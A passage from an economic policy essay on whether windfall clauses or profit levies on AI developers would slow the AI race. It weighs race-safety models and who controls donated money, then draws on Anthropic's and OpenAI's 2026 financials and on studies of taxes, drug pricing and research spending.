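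Real leaders may also be less willing to use a lead for safety than the leader in the model. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it felt free to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical, and that people will always find another Chinese advantage to worry about. If that is right, a transfer that shortens the American lead reduces safety by less than the table shows, because developers weren't going to use the time for safety anyway.

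Collecting the money after the race protects the lead but has other problems. Bova and colleagues concede that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise. The race may also have no clear finish, since a developer can earn enormous profits while rivals are still close behind. One compromise is to collect shares during the race and cash later. Larks is right that this makes little difference to a firm that can freely exchange shares for cash, but it would let a firm that finds outside money expensive keep cash it needs for research. And if only the leader has made the promise, investors may still give it less money during the race, which would shorten its lead.

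### Who controls the money

In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), Larks argues that the clause would give the executives running the race more to gain from winning. Profits normally belong to shareholders, and a chief executive has little say in how shareholders spend them. Under the clause, the winning firm's executives would probably decide where the donations went.

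One reader, Ben West, illustrated the argument with numbers, and Larks agreed with the summary. If a company makes $100 billion in profit, a chief executive who owns 10% of it gets $10 billion. If the company must donate half its profits, the executive gets only $5 billion but also decides where the donated $50 billion goes. The executive gains if directing a dollar of donations is worth more to them than keeping 10 cents. The break-even value always equals the executive's stake, so for a hired manager who owned 1%, it would be one cent.

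The clause would also make losing the race worse for technology executives. They often have strong political views and disagree with each other, and Larks thinks many of their causes would qualify as philanthropy. An executive who lost an ordinary race might still profit from owning shares in the winner through a retirement account. Under the clause, much of that money would instead go to causes a rival had chosen.

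Bova and colleagues assume that winner and loser value the donation equally, and the result changes if they don't. Suppose firms pledge half the prize, the winner values its donations as much as profit, and the loser considers them as bad as a disaster. Winning safely is still worth 1, but a rival's safe victory is worth 0.25 instead of 0.5. Effective enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and with a lead of 0.4, safety drops from 0.8 to 0.53. If winners value their donations as much as profit, a pledge makes the race more dangerous whenever losers mind a rival's donations more than its profits.

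Several replies involve taking the decision away from executives. Another reader pointed out that under O'Keefe and colleagues' outlines, the money would go to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that, as far as he knew, no signatory had set up a binding trust, and that management would have a lot of influence over its design. He expected even less from company boards, which he thought would stop an executive from buying yachts but probably not from choosing between an opera house and a civil liberties group. But O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting firms influence the spending to encourage them to sign, which would bring back some of the danger.

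Larks prefers to fix the beneficiaries beforehand. If every firm named the same ones, executives would not race to fund a favourite cause or to stop a rival from funding one they oppose. His candidates include the US government, the United Nations and everyone on Earth through equal cash payments, though he finds fault with all of them.

Shareholders could each direct a share of the donation proportional to their holdings. Larks accepted that this would remove the executives' extra prize, but shareholders who already give to charity could count their usual gifts towards the total, so the clause would leave their prize as large as before. Most of this argument doesn't apply to a tax, because executives don't decide how the government spends its revenue.

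### Paying the rivals

The recipients could also be the other developers or their investors. Larks lists investors in all firms building advanced AI among the possible beneficiaries and thinks paying them might make racing less attractive.

In the two-firm contest, paying the loser reduces research spending more than giving the same money to the public. If the winner pays the loser 20% of the $100 billion prize, the winner keeps $80 billion and the loser gets $20 billion, so winning is worth only $60 billion more than losing. Each firm then spends $15 billion on research, compared with $20 billion under a levy for the public and $25 billion with no transfer. Each firm's expected profit rises from $25 billion with no transfer to $35 billion, so both would agree to the arrangement, but the public would gain only a slower race.

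In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same payment cuts effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 if the loser values the money as its own profit. Pledging half the prize to moderately popular causes reduces effective enmity by less.

Timing matters even more here, because a transfer during the race strengthens the runner-up as well as weakening the leader. If taking a sum from the leader cuts its lead from 0.4 to 0.2, giving that sum to the runner-up could remove the remaining 0.2. The firms would then be level, and in this model a winner with no lead takes no precautions.

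Larks warns that such an arrangement would probably break antitrust law, and regulators would have reason to look closely at it. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reviews studies of industries such as airlines, banking and pharmaceuticals which find that shared investors can raise prices and discourage new competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, replies that many later studies contradict the best-known findings on airlines and banks. But those studies concern investors who happen to own shares in several competitors, and a contract that paid every losing developer would be much harder to defend.

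Payments to losers would also attract firms that never meant to win. A start-up could spend a little on research, lose, and collect its share. The developers would have to agree on who counted as a serious competitor, and they would have a strong incentive to include as few firms as possible.

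## Is AI research paid for out of profits?

A levy can take cash away from research only if the research depended on that cash. Some AI developers earn more than they can spend, while others rely on investors' money, so the same levy could affect them very differently.

A company deducts researchers' salaries and the rent on its computers before it calculates its profit, so this year's profit can't have paid for this year's research. At most, a levy on that profit takes money that would have paid for next year's research.

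### Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its finances on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company files before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the figures for the first half of the year. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives the nine-month totals. The computing costs in the right-hand column are the nine-month total minus the first-half figure.

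| Anthropic in 2026 | January to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments at the end | $131.7 billion | $131.8 billion |

Customers paid for nearly all of Anthropic's research in the first half. The company spent $2.4 billion running its models for them and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and fees to partners, which left about $10.7 billion of revenue. It spent $9.74 billion on research and development, according to R&D World, more than any of seven big drug companies did. Other overheads exceeded what remained, so Anthropic made a loss.

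Anthropic doesn't publish how it divides its computing power between research and customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion, or two thirds, of Anthropic's half-year computing bill went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Investors have given Anthropic much more money than it has used. By the end of September, it had raised $141.1 billion in equity since its founding and still had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used only about $9 billion more than it received from other sources, while customers had paid it $38 billion since the start of 2023. Mowshowitz (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company "has spent very little money".

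Anthropic's first profitable quarter was the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. A 20% levy on that profit would have taken $195 million, which is 0.15% of the cash the company held at the end of June and about three days of its computing costs at that quarter's rate. A levy assessed on the year so far would have taken nothing, because Anthropic lost $1.26 billion over those nine months.

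The definition of profit matters more than the rate here. The third-quarter loss includes a noncash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made $1.4 billion and owed $287 million. On its own adjusted measure, which also leaves out pay in shares, it made $4.1 billion over nine months and would have owed about $816 million. But it had a net loss of $104 billion, mostly because its rising valuation increased the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. A levy on net profit would therefore have taken nothing from Anthropic.

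Anthropic's share sale in November brought in far more than any of these levies would have taken. The company sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A group of suppliers and technology companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

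The sale also shows roughly what outside money costs. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). At that price, the 956 million new shares were worth about $13 billion more than Anthropic had received for them. If the shares were really worth $97, the company gave up $1.17 of value for every dollar it raised, and replacing the $195 million levy the same way would have cost its owners an extra $33 million. One day's trading is a poor guide to value, but even this fairly steep discount wouldn't make a small levy expensive to replace.

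Cash may not stay so plentiful, because Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $447.5 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, including $69.8 billion within a year of September. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that annual revenue has to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) classes 70% of a $630 billion group of the contracts as non-cancellable.

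If revenue grows that much, Anthropic can pay both a profits levy and its suppliers. If revenue disappoints, Anthropic may run short of cash, but it would have little profit to levy. The levy is a danger between these two cases, when a company is profitable on paper but has promised all its cash to suppliers.

A levy would first reduce Anthropic's idle cash. If that ran out, the company could stop its short-notice purchases of computing, which cost $5 billion in the third quarter, and then cancel the contracts that allow cancellation. It would cut research under the long-term contracts last, since it would owe the money whether or not it used the computers.

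### OpenAI

OpenAI publishes no comparable accounts, but figures from a presentation to investors became public in November. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its operating loss was $10.9 billion, up from a loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Comparing these figures directly with Anthropic's is slightly misleading because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The two companies still clearly pay for research in different ways, since OpenAI spends roughly two dollars for each dollar of revenue and investors cover the difference.

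Investors have supplied money on a large scale. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026), enough to cover its third-quarter loss eleven times. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026) reported that OpenAI collected another $11 billion in November, the first part of a round that could reach $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. That valuation was lower than the company had first sought, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026), and the $11 billion would cover only about one more quarter of similar losses.

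OpenAI is losing money, so a profits levy would take no cash from it. A 5% tax on revenue would add $500 million to its quarterly loss, which it would also have to raise from investors. Any effect on its research would have to come through how much investors are willing to pay for a share of its future profits.

### The technology giants

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are different because they had large profits before they began spending heavily on AI. The table uses their published results for 2025, which for Microsoft means the financial year that ended in June. Most of the capital spending is on data centres and their chips, which serve customers as well as research. The last column shows a 20% levy on the pre-tax profits implied by the tax figures Ramzanali cites.

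| Company | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Dividends and buybacks | 20% levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $165 billion | $91 billion | $56 billion | $28 billion |
| Microsoft | $136 billion | $65 billion | $43 billion | $20 billion |
| Meta | $116 billion | $72 billion | $32 billion | $16 billion |
| Amazon | $140 billion | $128 billion | none | $18 billion |

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all covered their capital spending from their own operations in 2025. All but Amazon could also have paid the levy by cutting shareholder payouts by about half, without cancelling any data centres. Amazon had only $11 billion left after its capital spending and paid shareholders nothing, so it would have had to draw on savings, borrow, or build less.

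There is some evidence that companies cut payments to shareholders first. As spending on data centres rose during 2025, Alphabet cut its buybacks from about $15 billion in the first quarter to $5.5 billion in the fourth, and Meta cut its own from about $13 billion to zero. Both kept paying dividends, which companies are more reluctant to cut.

That cushion has since shrunk. At the start of 2026, Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, Amazon about $200 billion and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Amazon's plan and even the low end of Alphabet's exceeded the cash their operations had produced in 2025. Their cash flow was growing, but the companies also borrowed. Alphabet sold more than $30 billion of bonds in February, including a 100-year bond. In October Meta was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s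 IPO filing opens the books* (2026). A company that has stopped buying back shares and already borrows to build would probably borrow more to pay a levy. It would owe interest on that debt, but the lenders who bought Alphabet's 100-year bond presumably don't think the company is short of money.

Some AI companies fund their research with money from investors rather than profits, but some of those investors are profitable AI companies themselves. Google has put about $23 billion into Anthropic and promised $20 billion more if it meets performance targets. Amazon has put in about $18 billion and may add $15 billion. A levy on Alphabet could therefore reduce research at Anthropic, if Alphabet protected its own laboratories and cut its investments in other companies instead. Some of the money Alphabet invests would return to it in any case. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn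 of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to pay Google's cloud business about $121 billion.

Debt also finances developers that have little profit of their own. Hindustan Times describes deals in which a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom guarantees the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another for $63 billion. Chips are now a large part of the cost of AI research, and lenders can repossess them, unlike a half-finished idea. AI research therefore depends less on internal cash than drug research or software does, although old chips lose value quickly and not every start-up can get a guarantee from Broadcom.

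### What happened when other companies gained or lost cash

Economists have studied the link between cash and research for decades, in companies much smaller than these. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen (2009) followed 1,347 listed American companies in seven high-tech industries from 1990 to 2004. They estimated how much of each company's research spending could be explained by its cash flow and the money it raised from new shares, after accounting for its previous research spending, its sales, fixed differences between companies, and conditions in each year.

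Young companies (those publicly listed for 15 years or less) did more research when they had more cash flow or sold more shares. Neither had a significant effect on research at mature companies. The estimated effects for young companies were large enough that changes in the supply of funding could explain most of the research boom of the 1990s and the decline that followed when the stock market fell.

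The difference makes sense because outside money costs young companies more, and they often have no profit to draw on and no dividend to cut in a bad year. They also can't easily pause their research, because researchers who leave take their knowledge with them.

Some young companies protect themselves by holding large reserves of cash. Brown and Petersen (2011), in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing*, estimated that young companies used their reserves to prevent about three quarters of the swings in research that the rise and fall in share sales between 1998 and 2002 would otherwise have caused. Anthropic is also young, but Understanding AI found that at the end of June it held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway. A levy on such a company would be more likely to reduce its reserves than its research.

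A well-known objection to studies of this kind is that better prospects, rather than cash, may cause the extra research spending. A popular model raises both a developer's cash flow and the prospects of its next model. Brown and colleagues can answer that prospects should matter to mature companies too, and those companies showed no link between cash flow and research spending. This answer is incomplete, because a good year may be a better sign of a young company's future than of an old one's.

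Steven Kaplan and Luigi Zingales (1997) raised a related objection in *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* They read the annual reports of 49 companies that an earlier study had treated as short of money. In about 85% of the years they examined, the companies could have invested more than they did. Investment also followed cash flow most closely in the companies with the least trouble raising money, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

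A better test is to look at what companies do with money they receive for reasons unrelated to their prospects. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, 1994) studied 11 companies that received large sums from lawsuits they had won or settled, which didn't improve their opportunities to invest. If capital markets worked perfectly, these companies would have had no reason to invest more, and would have returned to shareholders any money they couldn't use. Instead, managers tended to keep the money and spend it on acquisitions, many of them unsuccessful. Blanchard and colleagues concluded that the managers were mainly trying to keep their companies large and independent. The study supports the idea that cash changes what companies do, but not that it produces useful research. Eleven companies with poor prospects are also a weak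 basis for predicting the behaviour of AI developers, which think they have more good projects than they can pay for.

The American tax holiday of 2004 was a much larger test. Congress let multinationals bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of about 5% instead of up to 35%, on the understanding that they would spend the money on investment and jobs. Companies brought home about $300 billion. *Watch What I Do, Not What I Say* (Dhammika Dharmapala, Fritz Foley and Kristin Forbes, 2011) compared companies that stood to gain more from the holiday, such as those that normally faced a high tax on bringing profits home, with companies that stood to gain less. It did not compare them by how much they chose to bring home, because that might have depended on their plans.

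They found no increase in domestic investment, employment or research, even among companies that had lobbied for the holiday by promising such increases. Each extra dollar brought home increased payments to shareholders by 60 to 92 cents. The law barred companies from using the money for buybacks, but a company could put it toward salaries it would have paid anyway and spend the domestic money this freed up on buybacks.

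The companies in this study are more like Alphabet and Microsoft than like a start-up. If an extra dollar of profit would go to their shareholders, the shareholders would plausibly bear the loss of a dollar too. This isn't certain, because a company that can fund all its good projects wouldn't spend extra money on bad ones, but a large enough loss could still force it to give up good ones.

In *Cash Flow and Investment* (1997), Owen Lamont studied what oil companies did with their other businesses after the price of oil roughly halved in 1986. The prospects of these businesses had little to do with oil, yet the companies cut investment in them compared with other businesses in the same industries. Most of the cuts fell on businesses that the rest of the company had been subsidising. An AI laboratory funded by advertising profits is in much the same position, so this is the best evidence that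 a levy on a technology giant could reduce research. But Lamont measured investment in buildings and equipment, not research, and the oil companies lost far more than a 20% levy on profits would take. They were also cutting their businesses back, whereas the technology giants regard AI as the business they can least risk neglecting.

### When chips are scarcer than money

Developers in 2026 often couldn't simply buy more research, although the argument so far assumes they can. Anthropic's prospectus says the company has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than its computers could serve. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) explains that Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and had to buy the $5 billion of extra computing at short notice when demand exceeded those bookings. According to the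 prospectus, that computing cost "significantly more" than computing under long-term contracts.

If the supply of chips is fixed for a year or two, a levy changes who gets them rather than how many there are. Suppose chipmakers can sell 2 million chips this year whatever the price, and two developers are the only buyers. One has $60 billion to spend and the other $40 billion, so each chip sells for $50,000, and the developers get 1.2 million and 800,000. If a levy takes $10 billion from the first developer's budget, the price falls to $45,000, and the first developer gets about 1.11 million chips and the second about 890,000. The first developer's budget falls by 17%, but the number of chips it gets falls by only 7%, and the total number used for AI does not change.

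A levy that cut both budgets by 17% would change even less. The price of a chip would fall to about $41,700, so each developer would buy the same chips as before and do the same amount of research. The chipmakers would lose the $17 billion.

Other customers buy chips too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Suppose other customers spend as much on chips as the developers do. If a levy cuts the developers' budgets by a fifth, the price falls by 10% and the developers end up with 11% fewer chips. Companies that want to run AI rather than advance it buy those chips instead, so research falls by about half as much as the developers' budgets.

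The supply can also change over time. Lower prices give chipmakers and power companies less reason to build factories and power stations, which take years to complete. If supply eventually moved in proportion to price, a 20% cut in all spending on chips would reduce the number of chips by about 11%. A levy could therefore slow research several years later, even if it looked harmless in its first year.

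Researchers are scarce in a similar way. Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the American government spent more on research, much of the money went into higher salaries, because the number of scientists couldn't grow quickly. He concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. A levy should have the opposite effect, reducing salaries as well as research, although some researchers might then leave for other work. The effect on salaries matters less as AI takes over more of the work, because a developer that relies on its models for research needs chips more than staff. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added at the company in September.

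AI developers already rent chips from rivals. Anthropic has agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceXAI, which also develops its own models, and will pay about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either company can end the deal on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027, so the deal is one of the first things Anthropic could give up if a levy left it short of cash. The chips would still be in SpaceXAI's data centres, and SpaceXAI could train its own models on them or rent them to OpenAI. Anthropic would fall behind, and its rivals would do most of the research it had given up.

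## How much does research fall when the expected payoff falls?

A developer with more cash than it can spend may still do less research if it expects to keep less of what it wins. The lone developer in the payoff model cut its spending by 36% when a levy took a fifth of its prize, but that figure depends on an assumption about how fast the returns to research diminish. Economists have measured the actual response mainly by studying ordinary profit taxes and the market for medicines. In AI, the only direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which capped its investors' returns for more than six years.

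Economists usually express the response of research to expected profit as an elasticity, which here means the percentage change in research when the share of profit a firm keeps changes by 1%. A company whose tax rate rises from 7% to 8.5% keeps 91.5 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 93 cents, or 1.6% less. With an elasticity of 2, its research would fall by 3.2%.

### Taxes on ordinary profits

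American states change their corporate tax rates at different times, so economists can compare firms that face a change with similar firms that don't. Pennsylvania, for example, raised its top rate from 8.5% to 12.25% in 1991, while New Jersey kept its rate the same. *Do Corporate Taxes Hinder Innovation?* (Mukherjee, Singh and Žaldokas, 2015) compares listed companies in this way across 32 tax increases and 51 tax cuts between 1990 and 2006. It finds that a rise of 1.5 percentage points led about 37% of affected firms to file one fewer patent within two years. The average firm filed about nine patents a year, so the loss was roughly 4% of a year's patents, which implies an elasticity of about 2.5. Research spending and new product launches also fell.

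This is more than the theory of a neutral tax predicts, since American firms could deduct most research costs. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest two reasons. Inventors' pay depends on profits, and more inventors left their employers after a tax increase. Firms also started fewer risky projects, as they would if the government took a share of large gains without paying the same share of losses.

Tax cuts had little effect on research, perhaps because a company can lose a research team much faster than it can build one. If so, abolishing a levy that had reduced research might not restore it quickly. But Atanassov and Liu, using a different method and a shorter list of tax changes, found that cuts affected research more than increases did.

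Some of the missing patents may have moved to other states. Mukherjee and colleagues also compared firms in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which removes differences in local economic conditions. There, 67% of affected firms filed about one fewer patent, according to the economists' university (HKUST, 2017). But if an inventor leaves a firm in Pennsylvania for one in New Jersey, Pennsylvania loses patents and New Jersey gains them, so the gap between the two overstates the national loss.

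*Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2021) separated changes in how much inventors patent from changes in where they work by following individual Americans who had patented since 1920. At the state level, the elasticity of the number of patents to the share of profit that companies kept was between 1.3 and 2.8. For an individual inventor working for a company, it was only 0.49, and inventors outside companies showed no significant response to corporate tax. Company inventors were much more likely to live in states with low corporate taxes, and Akcigit and colleagues concluded that almost all of the state-level effect came from inventions changing location. National corporate taxes had a much smaller effect than state ones.

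A national levy on AI developers would apply equally in California and Texas, so 0.49 is a better guide than 2.8 unless the work moves abroad. The 0.49 figure may be slightly too low, because patent records leave out people whom taxes discouraged from ever becoming inventors. Akcigit and colleagues also found that inventors were less sensitive to personal taxes in places where many others worked in their field. AI researchers cluster around San Francisco, so they may be less likely than the average inventor to leave because of a tax.

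German towns set their own business tax rates, which average 17%. *Profit Taxation, R&D Spending, and Innovation* (Lichter, Löffler and colleagues, 2022) used about 7,300 changes in these rates between 1987 and 2013 to study how research sites in West Germany responded. More than 90% of the changes were increases, typically of about one percentage point. When a town raised its rate by 1%, from 17% to 17.17%, research spending fell by 1.15% and patents by 0.65%. An increase from 17% to 18% would therefore reduce research spending by nearly 7% and patents by about 4%. The 2025 version of the paper used more than 10,000 changes and again found a sizeable fall in both.

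These are large effects for a tax increase that reduces what a firm keeps by little more than 1%, and some of the research may have moved to sites in other towns. Firms employed fewer unskilled research staff and spent less on equipment, but they kept their scientists and engineers. They also kept up the research they paid outsiders to do, perhaps because long contracts made it hard to cut. Sites with more debt relative to sales cut more, which suggests part of the effect came from a shortage of finance.

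Lichter and colleagues calculate that research fell by 34 cents for each extra euro of tax. That ratio probably doesn't apply to AI developers. Together with the elasticity of 1.15, it implies that the German sites spent roughly 30 cents on research for every euro of local business tax, whereas Anthropic spends billions of dollars on research and has had little profit to tax.

### What drug companies do when the market shrinks

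Drug research is a closer parallel to the AI race than most corporate research is. Most drug candidates fail after years of spending, and a few very profitable successes pay for the rest. When a government lowers the price of successful drugs, it doesn't refund the cost of the failures, so a price cut resembles a levy without deductions.

In *Market Size in Innovation*, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used changes in the age of the American population to measure how drug research responds to demand. An ageing population needs more heart drugs, for instance, whether or not heart research has become easier. They found that a 1% larger market for a category of drugs led to about 5% more new non-generic drugs in that category. If that held for large changes, a 20% smaller market would produce 67% fewer new drugs.

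That is probably far too high for the industry as a whole. A company that switches from acne to heart disease adds to one category and subtracts from another, so research that has only moved can look like research gained or lost when categories are compared. *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) also found a much smaller response, using newer data and better methods. Its elasticity of 0.23 implies that the industry needs about $2.5 billion of additional revenue to produce one more new drug. A 20% fall in expected revenue would then reduce the number of new drugs by about 5%.

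The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, models the company decisions behind such numbers. A drug has to pass three phases of human trials, and the company decides before each one whether to continue. *CBO's Simulation Model of New Drug Development* (Adams 2021) reports average costs of about $25 million, $59 million and $255 million for the three phases. Suppose the chances of passing them are 60%, 35% and 60%, and a drug that passes all three earns the company $1,000 million after production and selling costs. Ignoring interest, the company expects to gain 0.6 × 1,000 − 255 = $345 million by starting phase III. It expects to gain 0.35 × 345 − 59, or about $62 million, by starting phase II. The table repeats the calculation for a drug that earns 20% less.

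| Decision | Expected gain if the drug earns $1,000 million | Expected gain if it earns $800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Start phase III | $345 million | $225 million |
| Start phase II | $62 million | $20 million |
| Start phase I | $12 million | −$13 million |

A 20% cut in earnings stops a company from starting a new drug, but not from continuing a similar one already in trials, because much of the money for that drug is already spent. The number of drugs reaching the market would therefore not fall for years.

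Adams simulated many such decisions under a policy that cut the expected returns of the most profitable fifth of drugs by 15% to 25%. The number of drugs entering phase III fell immediately by 0.6%, those entering phase II by 3%, and those entering phase I by 4%. With fewer drugs in trials, the number of new drugs reaching the market fell by 0.5% in the first decade, 5% in the second and 8% in the third. These estimates are quite uncertain, and in the middle two thirds of the simulations, the loss in the third decade ranged from 21 to 59 drugs.

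In 2019, the CBO had used a simpler method for H.R. 3, a similar bill that would have reduced worldwide revenue from new drugs by 19%. The CBO predicted 3% fewer drugs in the first decade and 10% fewer in the second, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Drug Pricing Reform*. The estimates from the two methods differ mostly in how soon the loss occurs.

The next table shows how far research would fall under each estimate if firms expected to keep 20% less. Except in the last row, the calculation raises 0.8 to the power of the elasticity. None of the tax studies observed a change anywhere near that large, so their rows are only a rough guide.

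| Study | What it measures | Elasticity | Fall after a 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Patents of firms in the state that raised its tax | about 2.5 | 43% |
| Akcigit and colleagues | All patents in a state, including those that moved | 1.3 to 2.8 | 25% to 46% |
| Akcigit and colleagues | Patents of individual company inventors | 0.49 | 10% |
| Acemoglu and Linn | New drugs in one category | about 5 | 67% |
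| Dubois and colleagues | New drugs | 0.23 | 5% |
| Adams | New drugs, after two decades | none (simulated) | 8% |

The large figures all come from comparing one place or type of product with another. Where relocation accounts for less of the change, research falls by 5% to 10%, well below the 36% in the payoff model. These figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because patents and new drugs are results of research, while the 36% is a fall in spending. The model's measure of results, the developer's chance of success, fell by only 20%.

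### Evidence since the 2022 drug law

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a mild test of these predictions. It lets Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, negotiate the prices of some of its best-selling drugs. The Congressional Budget Office's *Additional Information About Drug Price Negotiation and CBO's Simulation Model* (2023) estimates that the law would reduce worldwide revenue from new drugs by only 1% to 3%. The effect is small because the price cuts apply only to Medicare and start about a decade after a drug's launch, and because companies can adjust the launch prices of future drugs. The agency expected the law to prevent 13 of the 1,300 drugs that would otherwise be introduced over 30 years.

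Nobody can check that prediction directly yet, because most of the missing drugs would not have reached patients by now. The agency looked at venture capital instead and found that the share going to drug companies had risen since the law passed. This is weak evidence because it covers little more than a year, a share can rise while the total falls, and the data didn't separate early research from later work. The think tank FREOPP, in *Medicare Drug Price Negotiation Is Having a Minimal Impact on Pharma R&D*, estimated that the first round of negotiations would lead the 11 companies involved to develop 0.62 fewer new drugs in total. This estimate is also a projection.

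The law has also taken less from the companies than expected. The Congressional Budget Office's *Developments in CBO's Projections for Medicare Part D* reports that the savings from negotiation and from a related penalty on price rises were smaller than the agency first estimated. If research holds up, that may be partly because the cut was small.

*Investors and executives urge the Congressional Budget Office to adopt changes*, a letter from drug investors, disputes the agency's reading. It argues that the law has nearly eliminated the incentive to fund the earliest research on many small-molecule drugs for diseases of old age. Small-molecule drugs, usually pills, face negotiated prices four years earlier than drugs made from living cells. The signatories have money at stake, but the argument is plausible, and a count of all new drugs could miss a shift from one kind to the other.

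The Office of Health Economics, which does contract research, also thinks the agency may underestimate the harm. It objects in *Is the Revised Congressional Budget Office Model of New Drug Development* that the simulated company pursues any drug with a positive expected gain, however small, while real investors want a decent return. This objection is partly mistaken, because Adams already counts the return that investors require as a cost of each project. A better objection is that the model ignores research into new uses for existing drugs. About 65% of cancer drugs have more than one use, so much of that research could disappear without changing the number of new drugs.

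Researchers also disagree about which projects companies cut first. When Medicare began covering prescriptions in 2006 and the market grew, companies first developed more of the least novel drugs, according to a study that Adams cites. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins found in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* that this larger market had no effect on underlying biomedical research over the next decade. Lichter and colleagues found that German sites doing more basic research responded less to tax. These three findings suggest that a levy would mostly cut imitative or applied work. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, found that American firms cut risky projects after tax increases. An AI developer might therefore drop either a slightly better version of an existing product or its most ambitious experiment.

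### OpenAI's cap on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation, but donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted. In March 2019, its statement *OpenAI LP* announced a new company that could sell stakes to investors. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors as the risk fell.

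Such a cap deters investors more when more of their expected return comes from very unlikely successes. Suppose a $100 million stake has a 90% chance of returning nothing, a 9% chance of returning $1 billion and a 1% chance of returning $20 billion. Without a cap, the average return is $290 million. A cap of 100 times the stake limits the best outcome to $10 billion and reduces the average to $190 million, so the investment is still very attractive. A cap of ten times reduces the average to $100 million, and the investor no longer expects any gain.

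The cap didn't prevent OpenAI from raising sums that were then very large. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. Fortune reported that Microsoft's share of the profits would be capped at $92 billion, about seven times its investment. OpenAI built GPT-3 and ChatGPT while the cap was in force, with no obvious sign that the cap slowed its research. But the company might have raised more without the cap, and nobody can observe whether it would have.

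Investors became less willing to accept the cap as the sums grew. In September 2024, Reuters reported in *OpenAI's stunning $150 billion valuation hinges on upending corporate structure* that a funding round depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the cap. The next month, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, investors could ask for their money back if the company failed to restructure within two years. That December, in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, OpenAI said that investors supplying so much capital needed conventional shares and a less unusual structure.

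In March 2025, OpenAI announced that its next funding round would raise $40 billion, mostly from the Japanese investor SoftBank, at a valuation of $300 billion. SoftBank stated that the total could fall by half, to $20 billion, if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

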